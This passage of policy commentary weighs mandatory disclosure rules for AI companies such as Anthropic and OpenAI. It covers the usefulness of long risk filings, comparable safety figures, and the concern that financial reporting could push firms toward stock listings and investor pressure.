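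A long report can be useful even if most people never read it. Few will finish the risk warnings in Anthropic's registration statement, but four nonprofits cited them in court within days, and journalists found the contracts in the statement's exhibits. Regulators can also ask for less text and more comparable figures, as they do with banks. A quarterly table of debts, serious incidents and days spent on testing would leave less room for vague language than another policy document.

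The concern about profit is a stronger objection to at least some of the proposals. Publishing accounts does not by itself create a daily share price or give new investors a vote, and OpenAI's largest shareholders can already demand its figures. But Reed expected that companies forced to report would have "powerful incentives" to list their shares as well, and listing would bring the pressure Altman says he wants to avoid. Requiring only financial reports could also worsen the problem Lipton raised by giving investors still more information than everyone else. Lawmakers could reduce this risk by requiring safety and social disclosures as well, and by letting directors put safety ahead of profit, as OpenAI's agreement with the attorneys general already requires.
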